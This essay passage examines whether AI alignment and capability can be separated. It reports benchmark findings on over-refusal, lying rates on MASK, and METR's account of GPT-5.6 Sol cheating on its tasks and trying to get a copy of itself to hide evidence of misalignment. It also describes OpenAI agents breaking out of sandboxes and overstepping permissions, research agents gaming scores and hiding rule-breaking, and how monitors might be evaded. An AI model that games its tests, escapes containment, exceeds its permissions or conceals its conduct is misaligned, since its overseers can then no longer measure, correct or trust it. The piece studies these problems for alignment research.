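The Brier score is the sum of a model's calibration error and a refinement term, and lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero and a refinement term of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, for a total of 0.24. A model that is always 90% confident and right 95% of the time has a calibration error of 0.05² = 0.0025 and a refinement term of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, for a total of 0.05. The second model is worse calibrated but gets a much better score because it is right more often. Among the chat models, good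 Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. When the researchers measured calibration error alone, the correlation was only 0.20.

A larger study two years later, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found much the same problem. Scores for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to each other, though in some cases inversely. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John go to the gym together and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that is bad at reasoning, and BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other tests of bias.

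Refusal was an exception. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones, and Desai and colleagues predicted the models' results better when they treated the two as separate traits. This makes it harder to say whether "alignment" as a whole has improved, since making a model more cautious can raise its score for refusing harmful requests while lowering its score for accepting harmless ones.

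### When a weak model looks safe

Tests of behaviour have the opposite weakness: a model may behave well only because it isn't able to behave worse. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined several tests for AI agents, including AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks and counts failed attempts as safe. Suppose a weak model refuses 20% of the tasks and completes a quarter of the rest. It completes 20% of all the tasks, so its safety score is 0.80. A stronger model that refuses 60% but completes nine-tenths of the rest completes 36% and scores only 0.64, although it refuses more often. The safest of 18 models on this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that also had one of the lowest scores for scientific knowledge.

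Wang and colleagues also compared models' general knowledge with their behaviour as agents. Knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, but weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40. Its correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 in a similarly expanded group. These unstable figures are weak evidence for any general rule, but they give little support to the idea that more knowledgeable models behave better. Models with similar knowledge behaved differently depending on which company built them, which suggests that companies' training choices matter, though the comparison can't establish the cause.

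*PropensityBench* (2025) scores how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, in which an AI spreads copies of itself. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measures capability with LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had listed as a benchmark for *alignment*. If some researchers use a leaderboard to measure alignment and others use it to measure capability, they are unlikely to agree on how closely the two are related.

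The clearest attempt to separate alignment from capability is a test of lying. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first gave a model a reason to misstate a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. They then asked it about the same fact neutrally, several times, to find out what it believed. If its statement under pressure contradicted that belief, they counted the statement as a lie. This comes close to Leike's test, because the neutral answers show that the model could have told the truth.

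None of the models in the researchers' main comparison was openly honest more than 46% of the time. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but tended to lie more (a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty). Part of the drop in honesty may be because the researchers didn't count a lie when a model had no consistent belief about the fact, so models that knew less had fewer opportunities to lie. Still, larger models did not become more honest as they became more accurate.

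### Eleven hours or 270

Misbehaviour can also make it hard to measure a model's capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

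Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also hid code in some intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to grade it. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR (2026) treated the attempts that involved cheating.

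| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures robust. The largest is far beyond what its tasks can measure. If a model succeeds at most tasks that take people a day, METR's tasks aren't long enough to show where the model fails half the time, so METR has to extrapolate. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

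The gap doesn't mean that Sol could do 270 hours of honest work. Each time Sol cheated, METR learned that it could find a loophole, but not whether it could have solved the task properly. Sol may have been able to solve some of these tasks, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. On others, it may have had no legitimate solution and cheated instead of reporting that. The answer to Leike's question differs between these two cases, and METR couldn't tell them apart.

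METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. This is good evidence that a highly capable model can still be badly aligned in some respects. It is weaker evidence that cheating rises with capability, because METR says a task's wording and the prompts in the surrounding software can also affect how often a model cheats.

METR also found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. So if the next model is caught cheating less often, it might be better aligned or just better at hiding it.

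### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's agents broke out of test and training environments in 2026. In the first major case, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation compromised outside accounts and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI quarantined the model and delayed the relevant training runs, according to Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to be offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and used a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

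Later that month, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, and Digital Trends summarises that report in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe, and it was less reliable at explaining what it had done.

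OpenAI had also reduced what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. The persistence that helps an agent get past a technical obstacle may also lead it to treat a missing permission as another obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). But persistence and respect for permissions aren't strictly incompatible. A good human assistant works hard to find a missing document and still asks before opening somebody's private email. OpenAI hadn't found a way to train this combination reliably.

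If capability technically depended on alignment, a developer who ignored alignment could not build a more capable model. GPT-6.1 Astra was already more capable when OpenAI decided not to release it, and a less cautious company could have released it. The pauses in training were also OpenAI's decisions, and it could end them by improving its containment, for example by closing the network gap, without changing what its models were trying to do.

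However, a more capable agent can be worth less if its developer ignores alignment. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 jobs, each worth $100, for a total of $7,000. Its successor completes 90, but oversteps its permissions on three of them and does $1,000 of damage each time. The successor is more capable, but its work is worth only $6,000 after subtracting the damage. A company that sells agents therefore has a commercial reason to fix this sort of misalignment, but only to the extent that customers notice the damage and the company bears the cost.

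Cheating can also spoil training. If an agent gets its answers from an outside chatbot, training rewards it for doing so, and it may learn little about solving the problem. Developers then need to prevent cheating to make the model more capable, which is the closest these incidents come to showing that capability technically depends on alignment. But stronger barriers may be enough to prevent the cheating, even if the agent would still cheat given the chance.

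### Sorting the research

Ngo thinks that the terms "alignment" and "capability" are much better suited to describing AIs than research, because discoveries often have uses that nobody planned. Interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, may help people both inspect its reasoning and improve its performance. AI critics that can find mistakes in a model's answers help catch misbehaviour, but they also improve training data. In one experiment, such critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

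Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since someone who thinks alignment is very difficult may regard most current work as useless or harmful. Much research is about neither alignment nor general capability, because it only improves performance at a narrow application.

Ngo suggests asking two other questions: whether the research deals with a model's worst behaviour or its average behaviour, and whether it tries to understand how the model thinks or just to make it work better. He classes research on worst cases and on how models think as alignment research, and engineering for better average performance as capability research, with a spectrum between them. Making models larger is at the capability end, and the mathematical study of agents, such as the work on Löb's theorem, is at the alignment end. A commenter largely agreed, and added that work at the alignment end is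 useful for capability too, whereas work at the capability end is often enough to advance capability but unlikely to be enough to solve alignment.

Ngo thinks the distinction between alignment and capability work can help someone choose what to work on, but isn't robust enough to organise a society around. The same people often do both kinds of work, and even specialists disagree about where the line is. He thinks alignment researchers would get nothing done if they had to prove that their work would never increase capability, just as renewable energy researchers would get nothing done if they had to avoid all carbon emissions.

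People who disagree with Ngo argue that little harm is done if alignment comes too early, but that the result could be a catastrophe if capability does. Unless we know that alignment is the easier problem, they say, it is needlessly risky to advance capability without a large benefit to alignment. Ngo disputes only that anyone knows which problem is easier.

A blurred line can also be good enough for many decisions. People may disagree about whether RLHF is alignment research, but work on faster chips plainly isn't. Some of Ngo's critics would avoid most of the borderline cases by stopping the training of large models until researchers broadly agreed on a safe design. Ngo opposes a ban on experiments because he doubts that people can solve alignment by thought alone. He compares that to asking medieval theologians to work out physics without experiments.

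But his objection to classifying research does not rule out all regulation. OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra by its behavior when it shelved the model, so it did not need to decide which of its researchers worked on alignment. A government could also avoid classifying research by limiting the size of training runs or requiring models to pass certain tests before release. If it relied on tests, however, models could cheat on them, as GPT-5.6 Sol has already done.

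## Can AI systems do the alignment work for their successors?

OpenAI's researchers had no reliable way to make GPT-6.1 Astra both persistent and careful about permissions. Some people hope that AI systems will discover such methods, with each generation working out how to align the next. Every gain in capability would then improve alignment research, and people could solve the two problems together even if they are different. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic notes that its models already help develop their successors and asks whether they could help alignment researchers as much.

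### A hundred copies read a contract

Paul Christiano, who thought people could leave goal stability to a human-level AI, also described how they might get from a weak system to a strong one. His term for this is capability amplification, and the aim is to make the system stronger without losing its alignment. The process has four steps:

1. Start with a weak system, A₀, that does what its users want on small tasks.
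2. Take a question that is too big for A₀, divide it into parts, and give each part to a copy of A₀. More copies combine the answers.
3. Train a new system, A₁, to give the group's answer on its own.
4. Repeat the process with copies of A₁.

Suppose A₀ can understand at most one page of text, and a buyer wants to know whether a 100-page contract lets the supplier raise the price after signing. A hundred copies read one page each and note anything that affects the price. Ten more each summarize ten of these notes, and a final copy reads the ten summaries and answers the buyer. The 111 copies answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

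The developers do this for thousands of contracts and train A₁ to produce the group's answer directly from the full text. A₁ can now read 100 pages by itself. A group of A₁ copies could then compare 100 such contracts, or 10,000 pages, and the developers would train A₂ to produce that group's answers. If nothing goes wrong, Aₙ can handle 100ⁿ pages after n rounds.

This approach is attractive because people never have to supervise a powerful system without help. The group that trains A₁ should be at least as capable as A₁, so it can also check A₁'s work.

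### Where the chain can break

The scheme works only if A₀ is aligned and the following holds for every n:

if Aₙ is aligned, then Aₙ₊₁ is aligned

Chalmers's argument for superintelligence applies the same kind of induction to capability. Christiano's scheme needs both inductions to hold, and one can fail while the other holds.

Alignment can fail when the copies work as a group, even if each does its part properly. Page 3 of the contract might define "price" to exclude delivery fees, while page 80 lets the supplier raise those fees at any time. Neither of the copies reading those pages sees a problem, so the last copy tells the buyer that the price is fixed. A fraudster could exploit the same weakness by dividing a scam into harmless-looking letters and spreadsheets, so that no copy sees enough of the plan to refuse.

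It can also fail when A₁ learns from the group. In nearly all the training contracts, the reassuring answer might also have been correct. A₁ could then learn to reassure buyers, and its developers might not notice until it read an unusual contract. Salib expects this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in highly capable systems.

Capability can also stall, because some questions may not divide into parts that a weaker system can answer. Developers would then be tempted to switch to a training method that makes the system stronger but gives no reason to expect it to stay aligned. Pu and colleagues point out that a revised improvement method might relax the standards for accepting a successor, so people would have to recheck any earlier guarantee.

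Even a small risk at each step adds up over a long chain, as it did for the paperclip AI.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the most detailed test of AI systems as alignment researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, they picked a small open model and asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train the misbehaviour out of it.

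Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program scored the model.

The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions. They were also forbidden to copy behaviour from Claude or any stronger model, since a small model might improve simply by imitating a better-behaved one. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read all the code and rejected methods that broke these rules.

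On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the three to five benchmarks for each fault using the geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

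The agents reduced all ten faults. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark unknown to the agents. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always helped in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents an average of 6.4 hours.

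Neither Chen and colleagues nor Anthropic treats this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. That is a serious handicap under the scoring rule. A method that fixed two benchmarks but missed the third would score zero, and a single trial would have revealed the problem. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's capabilities.

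The agents also made about 150 attempts at each fault, and when scores are noisy, the best of many is usually partly due to luck. If 150 methods all had a true score of 0.50, and random error typically moved the scores by 0.05, the best would appear to score about 0.63. The additional tests help to rule out luck as the whole explanation, but the measured margin over the human ideas is probably larger than the true one.

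Anthropic says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one. A chart in the same post makes the margin look larger. It shows Claude closing 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closing 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals.

The experiment is more convincing about cost. Running the language model cost about $4 per agent per hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips that trained the small models. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

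The agents mostly refined published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The version of the paper on Anthropic's blog has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized" describes these failures better, because people had already identified them and built tests for them. That would not be true of an unfamiliar fault in a superintelligence.

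### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

In most of these tests, a powerful model corrected much weaker ones, but a chain of successors needs weaker models to correct stronger ones. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already used agents to study how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. They report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers.

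Anthropic then ran a test closer to a real succession. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

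This is good evidence that a model can help align a somewhat stronger one, which is a single step in the induction. But Anthropic measured only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the two versions of Opus 4.8 might differ a lot in other ways. It also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as they would need to if developers align a model first and then train it to be more capable.

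Anthropic says it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly once Claude is better at alignment research than the best human researchers. Sonnet 5's success makes that plan more plausible for faults that people can measure.

### Models that edit their own principles

People could also let a model decide what its successor should value. Naam (2026), in *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, describes an experiment in which AI models edited the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model added rules to make itself more honest and more careful to protect people from harm. Each also gave more weight to the well-being of users and society than to that of the company that made it.

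Naam calls the result surprisingly positive, and it is better than finding that models delete such rules when they can. However, AI companies generally train their models to be honest and avoid harm, so the models may just have been extending what they had already learned. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether models support the principles they have than of whether they could find good ones without help.

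A better document also doesn't guarantee a better model. Someone still has to train the successor to follow it, and the successor may learn to sound principled without following it.

Ranking society's interests above the company's may stop a model from helping its maker cheat customers. But if the model wrongly believes that a correction would harm society, the same ranking gives it a reason to resist the correction.

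### Mistakes that look like solutions

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a plan for each AI to align the next could fail. The first AI might secretly sabotage the research. The AI and its human colleagues might find no solution, but they would at least know they had failed. Or they might produce a convincing solution with a serious error that nobody notices.

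Bowkis and colleagues focus on the undetected errors, which could occur even if the AI is trying to help. They argue that alignment research includes important tasks with no clear test of success, and that people are bad at supervising many of them. For example, researchers may have to decide whether good behaviour in a thousand simulations justifies giving an AI control of a power grid. An AI can write a persuasive report on this, but its readers have no known correct answer to check the conclusion against.

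Adding more AI reviewers may not help much. If five reviewers each catch 80% of errors, and their mistakes are independent, only about one error in 3,000 gets past all of them. But if the reviewers are all copies of one model, and one error in ten is of a kind that model never recognises, at least one error in ten will get through, however many copies there are. Capability amplification has the same weakness when it uses copies to check each other.

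People can reduce this problem by starting with work that is easier to check. For example, they might ask AI systems to build better lie detectors for language models, then test the detectors on models trained to tell known lies. If the detectors work, people can use them on the AI that is doing the harder research. This is a sensible way to begin, but the detectors may miss kinds of deception that nobody thought to include in the tests.

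Chen and colleagues avoided most of the difficulty by choosing faults that already had benchmarks, but some of their agents still tried to cheat. Anthropic found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records, or 2.4%. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, some built training data to resemble the tests, and some tried to hide that they had broken a rule. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs.

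The monitor that looked for cheating was also Opus 4.8. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most attempts, because the model still tends to reveal bad behaviour in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI whose thoughts gradually shift to concepts that people don't share, so that a monitor looking for recognisably bad thoughts would find nothing.

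### An AI that passes on its own flaws

An AI that does alignment research might align its successor with itself instead of with people, as Salib's paperclip AI would try to do.

A model might also do something like this without a plan. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) examines models that think of themselves as more than one individual. They accept other versions of themselves as substitutes and prefer to replicate themselves. These models might regard a successor as another self, which would give them a reason to make it like themselves even when instructed otherwise.

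Having people check the results helps, but it helps less as the successor becomes harder to understand. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that fully automated alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. If people hand the entire job to an AI, creating that AI is the last alignment work they do, so it must already be aligned well enough at that point.

He considers one possible exception, in which the AI consults perfect simulations of people and so continues to receive something like human advice. But nobody can make such simulations, and an imperfect one would rely on the AI's own model of what people want, which its makers needed to get right in the first place.

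Conitzer still thinks help from capable AI is a good idea. If a company is going to start recursive self-improvement anyway, he would rather it had an automated alignment process than none. But he calls relying on this process for safety a "Hail Mary".

### Will the help arrive in time?

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI capable of solving alignment would already be too dangerous to trust with the task, and that weaker systems can do only part of the work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about a strategy he calls "AI for AI safety". He thinks there may be a period when AI systems can contribute a lot to safety but are still too weak to overpower people. People could then use them for alignment research and to improve monitoring and computer security, which might make the period last longer.

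How much it helps to have AI do alignment research depends on whether AI speeds up capability research even more. Suppose that at the present pace, people would solve alignment in 10 years and build a superintelligence in 20. If AI makes alignment research 3 times as fast and capability research 10 times as fast, alignment will take about 3.3 years and superintelligence only 2, so superintelligence will arrive before alignment is solved.

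Capability research may well gain more than alignment research, because a better score on a hard task is easier to recognise than a better argument for trusting an AI. Anthropic's experiment shows that agents can also make rapid progress on alignment when they have a score to improve, but the harder problems that worry Bowkis and colleagues have no such score. Companies could compensate by using more of their computing power for alignment, or by delaying the next model until the alignment work is finished.

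Not all researchers at the companies claim that alignment work is on schedule. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Singh (2026) reports in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that recursive self-improvement was happening faster than the company had expected.

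Anthropic's official account of the consequences, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's post *When AI builds itself* (2026), is calmer. It says that recursive improvement alone needn't bring immediate changes to industry or society. For example, even a more intelligent AI would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. The post still encourages people to work out how they could slow or pause the technology.

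These delays in the outside world give less protection against a badly aligned successor. A drug trial takes years no matter how intelligent the researcher is, but an AI could train its successor, and pass on a flaw, without waiting for one.

### Three pictures of what happens next

Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, thinks people lack a clear framework for predicting what recursive self-improvement would do. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group tried to list the conditions under which starting the process would make sense. Some members wanted stronger cybersecurity first, while others wanted a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with the good of humanity. Another condition, which Conitzer thinks was meant seriously, was that the AI should not take over most of the universe with space probes.

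He concluded that the members were imagining different futures. The process might fizzle out, but if it didn't, he saw three levels of change:

- The AI is a much stronger version of today's systems. It breaks into computers and proves theorems easily, but affects the physical world mainly through existing connections.
- The AI acts directly in the physical world, for example by running factories that build robots, but people can still follow its reasoning.
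- The AI thinks in terms that people can't understand at all.

At the third level, even an AI that wanted advice from people might be unable to get anything useful. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather eat or go to the park, but it can't understand the choice between countries, even after the move.

Each level needs different alignment research. Better cybersecurity helps most at the first level. Human inspectors may still be useful at the second, if they have enough time. At the third, inspection fails, and people can't gradually correct the AI's understanding of what they want. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would show that the second level is likely and the third is not. He wants such questions to be clearer before anyone starts the process.

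### Whether to start when someone else might

Conitzer also analyses the decision as a game between two players, such as two companies or two countries. Each can start recursive self-improvement or hold back. A player who starts gains 1, and the process causes expected damage of r to both players. If both start and the risks add up, each gets 1 − 2r. If the second process adds no further risk, each gets 1 − r.

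| Damage, r | If the risks add up | If the second process adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and get 1/2 | Both start and get 3/4 |
| 3/4 | Both start and get −1/2 | Both start and get 1/4 |
| 3/2 | Neither starts, and both get 0 | Either neither starts, or both start and get −1/2 |

The race to build powerful AI, often called a prisoner's dilemma, is one in this game only when the risks add up and r is between 1/2 and 1. In that case, each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither did. If r is below 1/2, both players benefit from going ahead, and if it is above 1, starting harms even the player who does it.

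The last cell of the table is a stag hunt, which Salib thought might describe the building of AI. If one player has already started, the other can't avoid the danger and may as well take the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other loses nothing by lighting some too, although both would be better off if neither did. He suggests they might both do it out of habit, because they used to light tiny candles and the shops now sell only enormous ones. Similarly, AI companies are used to pushing ahead with less dangerous systems and may expect each other to continue.

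The real risks probably add up only in part. A player whose rival has started should then compare the benefit of joining in with the *extra* damage it would cause. With r at 3/2, if the second process adds half as much damage as the first, the extra damage is 3/4 and the benefit is 1. The player still gains by joining in, so both players could remain stuck in the bad outcome.

Automated alignment research could change the game by reducing r, but a partial success might leave the players worse off. Suppose the risks add up and the research halves r from 3/2 to 3/4. Two players who would have held back now both start, and each gets −1/2 instead of 0. If the research contains an unnoticed error, the players might believe that r is 1/4 when it is still 3/2. Both would then start, expecting to gain 1/2, and each would get −2.
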